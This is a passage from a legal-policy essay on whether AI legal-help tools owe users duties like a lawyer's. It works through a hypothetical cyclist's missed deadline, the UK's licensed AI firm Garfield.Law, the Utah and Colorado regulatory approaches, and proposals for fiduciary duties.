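Rulings from 2026 in related cases have been about procedure. In April, for example, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a part in a man killing his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled that the case could proceed alongside related state cases, but didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable.

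Medical regulators have also gone to court. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asks a court to stop Character.AI's owner from practicing medicine unlawfully. The statute it relies on doesn't require the state to show that anyone was hurt. This makes it easier to stop a dangerous service early, but as with bans on unlicensed legal practice, an order against the company wouldn't compensate a user who had already followed bad advice.

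### Whether these laws are enough

Some people in the legal technology industry think existing law already protects users well. In *Scaling Justice*, Markovich (2025) argues that consumer protection laws provide "robust safeguards" and that product liability law and state attorneys general give people recourse when a legal tool harms them. In her 2026 article, she proposes that regulators ask whether a tool misleads people, works as advertised and causes demonstrable harm, instead of whether it practices law. She warns that liability for merely offering a tool would discourage investment in tools that poor people need. Markovich runs the Justice Technology Association, whose members sell such tools and would benefit from lighter rules.

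Markovich's argument suits a case like DoNotPay's, where the FTC could compare the company's advertising with the testing it had done, but it doesn't suit the cyclist's case well. The vendor didn't mislead the cyclist, and the tool answered questions with no guarantee of accuracy, as its terms said it would. None of the laws Markovich relies on clearly requires anyone to compensate the cyclist for her demonstrable harm of $100,000.

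Like other supporters of these tools, Markovich compares them with having no help at all. That comparison is less fair for the cyclist than for a tenant who could never have found a lawyer. Injury lawyers commonly offer a free first meeting and take their fee from the winnings, so the cyclist could have had a lawyer, and a reassuring answer from a chatbot may have kept her from getting one.

She also argues that regulators should have to prove with data that legal tools cause harm. Such data would be hard to collect in cases like this one, because the cyclist might never learn that the tool left something out, and if she did, her complaint might end in private arbitration.

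These users still have claims that could succeed against a vendor that advertises a substitute for a lawyer, promises to track deadlines or states a false deadline. A court could also extend a lawyer's standard of care to vendors, but the cyclist would need somebody to argue for that. On a one-third contingency fee, a lawyer would earn about $33,000 by winning the full amount. With a one-in-five chance of winning, the expected fee is about $6,700, which might not cover the expert witnesses. Vendors also have an incentive to promise as little as possible, since most of the user's better claims depend on what the vendor has promised or advertised.

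The cyclist would have been in a much better position if a California lawyer had heard her story and given the same answer, although she would still have had to prove that her lost claim was a good one.

| | A lawyer omits the time limit | An AI tool omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Clear once she is a client | Disputed |
| Purely financial loss | Recoverable in malpractice | Usually not recoverable in negligence or product liability |
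| Silence about the deadline | Can be malpractice in itself | Not enough for negligent misrepresentation in California |
| Proof that she would have beaten the driver | Required | Required in negligence |
| Advance limit on liability | Forbidden in California | Common, often about what she paid |
| Complaint to a licensing authority | Possible | Not possible |
| Ability to pay | Often insured, though most states don't require it | Ranges from a very rich company to a startup with no assets |
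| Likely recovery | Up to $100,000 | Nothing or a refund, unless the vendor deceived her or a court recognizes a new duty |

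## Licences, enforcement policies and laws that would attach client duties to AI services

The cyclist could expect little from the vendor because it never owed her a lawyer's duties to a client. A government could change that by licensing AI companies as law firms or by imposing duties on them by statute. It could also let unlicensed companies give legal help on certain conditions, though those conditions may not create any duty to the user.

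### Garfield.Law

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, where people who aren't lawyers may own law firms. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* shows that it licensed one such firm, Garfield.Law Limited, on March 14, 2025. The SRA announced the decision on May 6, according to the law firm Dechert, and called Garfield the first purely AI-based firm it had authorized. Its founders are Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist.

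Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The client uploads an unpaid invoice, and the software checks whether the claim is too old and whether the debtor seems able to pay. It charges £2 to draft a polite reminder and £7.50 to draft a formal letter threatening a claim, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. If the debtor still doesn't pay, Garfield can start the court case, respond to a defence and prepare the papers for trial.

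Young spent eight months getting the licence. The SRA wanted to know how the firm would check its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Two limits on the system reassured the SRA. The software can't propose case law, which removes the risk of invented precedents and does little to reduce its usefulness, since most small debt cases depend on the facts. The client also has to approve each step. That keeps the client in control but is a weak check for legal errors. A plumber, for example, can confirm that a letter states the right amount but probably not that the time limit is right.

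The SRA's code of conduct for firms makes the firm itself responsible for ensuring that its service is "competent and delivered in a timely manner", which roughly combines Model Rules 1.1 and 1.3. The firm remains accountable for work it carries out through others. A separate code puts the same duty on each solicitor, and the SRA holds named solicitors responsible for everything Garfield's system produces. Young is also the firm's compliance officer, and in a podcast interview, the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*, he described himself as accountable to both the regulator and the judges.

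Suppose a freelancer brings Garfield a £9,000 invoice that is almost six years old, which is the usual time limit for contract claims in England. The software misreads the date, and she loses the right to sue. Unlike the cyclist, she has several places to turn:

- She can complain to the firm and then, as WTW's *Providing a proper standard of service* (2026) explains, to the Legal Ombudsman. The ombudsman takes complaints from individuals and very small businesses and can order up to £50,000 in compensation, far more than the largest debt Garfield handles.
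- She can sue the firm for negligence, and its compulsory insurance should cover the award. The minimum for a company has been £3 million per claim.
- She can report the firm to the SRA, which can act against the firm, its managers or its staff if the failure was serious.

She is also more likely to find out what happened, because the code requires a firm to be open with clients when something goes wrong and to put it right if possible. The cyclist's vendor had no clear duty to tell her anything.

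It is less clear what competence requires of a firm whose staff don't read most of its output. At launch Young was checking the documents in live claims himself, but he planned to move to risk-based sampling. If the firm read one file in 20 at random, a mistake in a single file would have a 95% chance of going unread. A fault that affected 100 files would have about a 99% chance of appearing in at least one file the firm read (1 − 0.95^100). Sampling therefore protects future clients better than the client whose file contains the first mistake. Concentrating on risky files would help if the firm knows which ones they are. But the firm still owes competent work on the files it doesn't read, and is responsible for them.

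Garfield won its first trial in May 2026. Its client, the freelancer Tamires Taquidir, recovered about £7,000 from a hospitality business that had a conventional law firm representing it throughout, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win*. The Law Gazette reports that Garfield prepared four witness statements and the trial papers but hired a barrister for the three-hour hearing. One win is weak evidence of competence, but the case does show the firm bringing in a person for work its software couldn't do, as a competent lawyer brings in a specialist.

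Other firms have followed. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that Lawfairy, a technology-only firm, completed its first consumer case by helping a Swiss national get a UK visa. *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (Legal Futures, 2026) describes Conclusive Legal, which offers fixed-price litigation and calls itself "human first".

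It is too early to say whether these firms serve clients as well as ordinary firms do. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, but they came from across the profession. The SRA responded with a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), to everyone it regulates.

The English system also leaves out the most common kind of AI legal help. England reserves only a short list of legal activities for authorized people, and ordinary legal advice isn't on it. Garfield needed a licence because it conducts litigation. A chatbot that tells an English tenant how long she has to respond doesn't need one, so the tenant gets none of the freelancer's protections. This difference matters more because Garfield's clients are creditors, and some of the people they pursue will have only a chatbot to help them.

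### Arizona and Utah

Bridget McCormack, who interviewed Young for the podcast, told him she didn't know of any American jurisdiction ready to approve a firm like his. Arizona and Utah have come closest.

Arizona abolished its version of Rule 5.4, the ban on nonlawyers owning law firms, in January 2021. The state now licenses alternative business structures, which nonlawyers may own as long as a compliance lawyer oversees them. It has licensed well over 100, including Eudia Counsel, which opened in 2025 to do corporate legal work with AI, and a firm owned by LegalZoom. But the change did not affect who may practice law. Lawyers in these firms still owe clients competence and diligence, and a client can complain about the lawyer or the firm, or sue for malpractice. An Arizona firm that wanted to copy Garfield would need lawyers to take responsibility for the software's advice, much as Garfield's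 solicitors do.

Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox in August 2020, in which approved companies can operate under supervision. The court can waive its rules on who can own a law firm and the ban on unlicensed practice for these companies, so software can give legal advice with no lawyer involved. One participant, Rasa Legal, uses software to tell people whether they can clear their criminal records.

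The sandbox's office watches for three harms to consumers: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, losing legal rights through ignorance or bad advice, and buying a service they didn't need. The cyclist's missed deadline would be a clear example of lost rights. But the court told the office to judge a service's risks by comparison with the legal help people can get now. That is a lower standard than Rule 1.1, under which a lawyer can't excuse poor work by pointing out that the client had nobody else to turn to. A company that harms consumers can lose its place in the sandbox, but a user who wants compensation generally has to rely on ordinary law.

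Participants must report complaints, and they have reported few compared with the number of services they provide. The low rate is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about AI because lawyers were involved in most of those services. Also, people who never learn that a tool gave them bad advice don't complain. Bednarz and colleagues call the evidence on consumer outcomes limited and advise regulators not to base broad claims on it.

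Utah narrowed the sandbox in 2024 to focus on people the legal market serves badly, and by 2025 only about a dozen companies remained. A committee the court set up in May 2025 has since recommended making the sandbox's successes permanent through rule changes, and one of its subcommittees is studying AI and unlicensed practice. Washington State began a similar pilot in October 2025.

A regulator can approve a service without imposing a lawyer's duties on it. In Ontario's sandbox, a by-law excludes participants' services from the definition of "legal services" while they take part. This solves the company's licensing problem, but it also takes the company's work outside the category to which a lawyer's duties apply.

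### Colorado's non-prosecution policy

Colorado's rules define the unauthorized practice of law broadly enough to include owning a website, app or bot that provides services "involving the exercise of legal judgment". The state has not changed that definition, but in September 2025 its Supreme Court's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which also disciplines lawyers, published a policy of generally not prosecuting companies that meet certain conditions. Bednarz and colleagues, who reprint the policy in their toolkit for the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System (IAALS) and Duke University, say it was the first of its kind in the country.

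A provider without a law licence has to meet five conditions:

- **Excluded matters.** It stays out of cases that could lead to imprisonment or juvenile detention, other than evictions, and cases that may involve a child's safety or end someone's custody or parental rights.
- **Lawyer involvement.** A licensed lawyer supervises the work, or serves as compliance officer and enforces quality controls on the legal advice.
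- **Disclaimer.** It tells people clearly that it is not a lawyer, a licensed paraprofessional or a law firm.
- **Privacy.** It tells each user whether it stores their information and who can see it.
- **Acknowledgment.** Each user accepts the privacy policies and acknowledges that they are not getting advice from a lawyer or hiring one.

The provider also loses the policy's protection if there is evidence that it:

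- claimed to represent someone, or told a user to hide its role;
- advertised deceptively, claimed to be as good as a lawyer, or guaranteed a result;
- directly harmed a user through gross negligence, recklessness or intentional conduct;
- kept payment for work it didn't do;
- caused someone to lose legal rights without taking reasonable steps to warn them of that risk;
- prejudiced the administration of justice, for example by not taking reasonable steps to avoid invented cases, or by knowingly letting users abuse the courts.

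If the cyclist's crash and her vendor were both in Colorado, the condition about gross negligence would not help her, because leaving out the time limit was probably not grossly negligent. The condition about lost rights is more promising, because she lost her claim and nobody warned her that she might. According to the toolkit, this condition was meant to mirror the warnings a lawyer would give in a consultation. But the vendor could reply that a general notice about deadlines was a reasonable step, and the policy doesn't specify whether it would be.

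If the cyclist is right, the office could prosecute the vendor for unauthorized practice, but the policy gives her no right to sue. The vendor can't use the policy as a defense in a private lawsuit, so she keeps the negligence, contract and consumer claims she already had. The policy is a pilot lasting no more than three years, has no legal force, and doesn't bind the office's future leaders.

Colorado therefore tolerates the service, and its policy treats these tools as offering more than information, referring to "the legal advice and legal services being provided". But the user has to acknowledge that no lawyer is advising her. Under the Restatement's section 14 test, that acknowledgment is strong evidence that she never became anyone's client, even though the policy requires a lawyer to stand behind the product.

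The drafters apparently wanted that lawyer involved because they thought legal expertise would make the advice more accurate and a lawyer's involvement would make it easier for the office to act if someone was harmed. But the company's work is still unauthorized practice, and lawyers may not help others engage in it. Bednarz and colleagues doubt that Colorado meant to expose compliance lawyers to discipline, but recommend guidance to clarify this.

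The acknowledgment also requires less explanation than the consent a lawyer needs from a client. Colorado's professional rules define informed consent as agreement given after an explanation of the material risks and reasonable alternatives. The working group deliberately left that definition out because it thought a clear statement that no lawyer was providing the service was enough.

North Carolina has asked for more since 2016. Its ban on unauthorized practice exempts websites that generate legal documents if a licensed lawyer has reviewed the templates and the company doesn't disclaim liability or limit the damages a customer can recover. A condition like the second would remove the cyclist's $240 cap. She could then pursue whatever claims she had for their full value, though she still wouldn't have a duty of care to sue on.

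Colorado's conditions also fit general-purpose chatbots badly. ChatGPT will discuss a custody dispute with anyone who asks, so OpenAI could hardly meet the condition on excluded matters. Regulators have mostly left the makers of these chatbots alone. Some people at the workshops behind the toolkit complained that small legal companies shouldn't have to worry about prosecution if OpenAI and Google don't.

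Users have more reason to complain than the small companies. If most people take their legal questions to general chatbots, Colorado's safeguards will mainly protect the minority who use a specialized tool. *Regulating AI in the Delivery of Consumer-Facing Legal Services* (Bednarz and Byram, 2025) describes research by Margaret Hagan of Stanford, who watched people use AI for legal problems. Their trust in the AI rose after they tried it, largely because they trusted the big companies behind it, and some relied on its answers completely.

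### What the toolkit would add

Bednarz and colleagues list 16 components that a state could put in its own policy. Twelve correspond to parts of Colorado's policy, and the other four (insurance, escalation, wind-down and a right to cure) came from the workshops. The table compares these four, and some parts of Colorado's policy, with lawyers' duties.

| Component | Closest duty of a lawyer | Where it falls short |
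|---|---|---|
| Expert involvement | Competence | The expert may never see the user's question |
| Reasonable steps to avoid false output | Competence | Covers errors in the answer better than omissions |
| Escalation, meaning telling users when they need a stronger tool or a professional | Competence, which includes knowing when to refer a client | Nobody has to take the case |
| Wind-down, with notice, access to data and referrals | Diligence, and the duty to protect a client on withdrawing | Written for shutdowns that a regulator orders |
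| Refunds | Duties about fees | Returns the price, not the loss |
| Insurance | None in most states | Pays only if the provider is liable |
| A right to cure, meaning a chance to fix a fault before prosecution | None | Protects the provider |

Only Oregon and Idaho require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, so an insurance requirement for AI tools would have no counterpart in most states' rules for lawyers. Users of these tools may need the protection more than lawyers' clients do, since a startup can fail and leave no money to pay their claims. But insurance is of little use unless the vendor also owes users a duty. An insurer that covers the vendor's legal liability would owe the cyclist nothing if the vendor wasn't liable to her.

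The right to cure suits software fairly well. A vendor that learns its tool miscounts court holidays can correct the error for every user, and the threat of immediate prosecution might discourage it from admitting the problem. Bednarz and colleagues would exclude fraud and repeat offenses, and would let users already harmed keep their claims.

The wind-down component would help a tenant if a regulator shut down her AI tool, but not if her subscription lapsed halfway through her case.

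Several of a lawyer's duties have no counterpart among the toolkit's 16 components. None requires a tool to ask for the facts it needs, despite the toolkit's advice to gather them early. None requires a tool to act promptly or follow a case to its end. None specifically addresses conflicts of interest, such as a tool recommending a law firm that pays for referrals.

A state could fill part of the gap with little burden by requiring a tool to ask when and where the events happened before discussing a claim, to state any deadline it finds, and to tell the user plainly that nobody will track that deadline. A lawyer who answers a single question already owes at least this much diligence. These steps would have helped the cyclist more than any of the disclaimers.

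Requiring a lawyer to check every answer would cost far more than requiring one to oversee the tool. If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends six minutes on each answer, every question costs $30 more. A compliance lawyer paid $200,000 a year to oversee a tool that answers a million questions a year adds 20 cents per question. Colorado allows the cheaper arrangement, and some workshop participants worried that even this would raise prices and protect lawyers from competition. But a compliance lawyer can only test the tool and set its rules, so they will usually miss a mistake in one person's answer.

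### Fiduciary duties

A legislature could also make AI companies fiduciaries of their users without requiring a licence. The best-known version of this idea comes from Jack Balkin, the Yale law professor who wrote with Ian Ayres about AI agents. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he argued that some online companies are in much the same position as doctors and lawyers, because they invite users' trust and learn a great deal about them, while users can't see what the companies do with the information. He proposed that these companies owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

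Balkin's main concern was personal data. A lawyer who sells a client's secrets can't use freedom of speech as a defence, and Balkin argued that the law could restrict what online companies do with users' data for the same reason. He also thought most of these companies should owe their users less than a lawyer owes clients, because people don't expect a social network to look after their interests generally. People do expect that of an adviser, so an AI legal tool arguably should owe its users more than the companies Balkin usually used as examples.

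Legislators have also concentrated on data. US senators introduced the Data Care Act in 2018 and again in 2021, but it never passed. It would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online companies that handle personal data. Only the FTC and state attorneys general could have enforced it, so users could not have sued under it. The European Union's Data Governance Act requires certain companies that manage the sharing of people's data to act in those people's best interests, but it doesn't cover legal advice.

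Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, ask how a company that already owes fiduciary duties can build software that complies with them. They define Fiduciary AI as AI that upholds its operator's duties, which leaves aside whether software could owe any of its own. In their procedure, the designer first identifies the setting and the people the system serves, then works out what is in those people's best interests. Loyalty means aligning the system with those interests, and care means following the good practices of the field. A firm like Garfield could use this procedure today.

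They also offer a reason for such duties that fits legal tools well. A contract between an expert and a customer can't cover everything, because the customer doesn't know what to ask for. The cyclist would never have thought to ask for a promise that the tool would mention time limits. A duty of loyalty and care supplies the terms the two sides would have agreed to if bargaining were easy.

Courts sometimes find a fiduciary relationship without a statute. Benthall and Shekman list circumstances that point to such a relationship: the adviser cultivates trust and claims expertise, and the other person relies on the advice and trusts the adviser completely. A company that advertises an "AI lawyer" might fit most of this description, but its warnings about mistakes would make complete trust hard to prove.

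Erickson argues that companies owe duties because they have designed chatbots that behave like attentive advisers, whereas Balkin bases the duties mainly on the power companies get from information. Erickson's argument answers the objection that a chatbot is only a tool, since companies design chatbots, unlike ordinary tools, to seem to understand people's problems. Placing the duties on the companies also avoids the problem of binding software.

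Under this approach, a company could escape the duty by making its product less friendly. If the cyclist had typed her story into a plain search box and got back a dry paragraph that left out the time limit, she would have lost the same $100,000. For legal advice, it makes more sense to base the duty on whether the tool applies the law to the user's own facts.

A duty of loyalty alone wouldn't help the cyclist much. The vendor made no money from leaving out the deadline, and Erickson accepts that a fiduciary can make honest mistakes. The duty is better suited to a tool that hides a conflict of interest, flatters users to keep them subscribed, or sells what they reveal about their cases. To help the cyclist, a statute would have to create a duty of care that covers purely financial loss, let her sue, and stop the vendor from limiting its liability in its terms of use. With those provisions,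 calling the vendor a fiduciary would add little to her claim.

### Objections to fiduciary duties

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the most influential criticism of Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Khan later chaired the FTC when it brought its case against DoNotPay. The paper points out that a company's directors already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes money by keeping people online and showing them advertisements, loyalty to users would mean giving up some of that profit, which would conflict with the directors' existing duties.

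This objection isn't decisive legally, because directors have to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, and that would include a statutory duty to users. It is stronger as a prediction about behavior. Managers who answer to investors will tend to interpret a vague duty narrowly, especially if users can't easily tell when the company has breached it. Specific bans, such as one on taking referral fees from law firms, would be harder to interpret that way.

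Loyalty is also difficult for a company with millions of users, because some of them are suing each other. A lawyer can't represent both the landlord and the tenant in an eviction case, but a popular chatbot probably advises both sides of many such cases every day. Under the lawyer's rule, the vendor would have to identify each user's opponent and turn one of them away. Benthall and Shekman describe a more flexible duty from trust law. A trustee with several beneficiaries may weigh their competing interests, but can't let self-interest or favoritism influence the balance. That duty doesn't quite fit a lawsuit either, because each side wants an adviser who is trying to help it win. A statute might do better to require the vendor to keep each user's information from the other side, and to give neither of them worse help because the other pays more.

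Critics also object that "loyalty" and "best interests" are too vague to guide an engineer. Benthall and Shekman answer that courts and legislatures gradually turn broad duties into specific ones. In 1830 a Massachusetts court told trustees to invest as a prudent man would, and lawmakers have since reworked that standard to fit modern investment theory. That change took well over a century, and neither vendors nor tenants can wait that long. A legislature could instead write the specific duties itself. Benthall and Shekman's list of possible duties for AI assistants includes asking users for adequate input, which for a legal tool would mean asking about the facts before giving advice.

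The access-to-justice objection to New York's original bill also applies here, and matters most for people like the tenant. Vendors might charge her more to cover the cost of new duties, or stop answering her questions. Erickson replies that doctors and law firms could make the same complaint about their own duties, yet they manage to bear the cost. But many people can't afford doctors or lawyers, and the cost of those duties may be part of the reason.

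Garfield is better evidence of how client duties affect prices. It owes its clients competent and timely work and carries compulsory insurance, yet it charges £7.50 for a formal letter, so a full set of duties evidently doesn't have to make AI legal help expensive. But Garfield handles one kind of claim with a predictable procedure, and once a case begins it relies on fixed costs that the rules let a successful claimant recover from the debtor. A tenant defending an eviction has no debt to collect, and her case may depend on local rules, the condition of the heating and what the landlord said last winter. Bednarz and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that the market alone will ever serve people like her well, and want public money for court-run tools and legal aid alongside any change in the rules. If a legislature wants AI services to help such tenants and owe them these duties, it may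 have to pay for some of the insurance and supervision.
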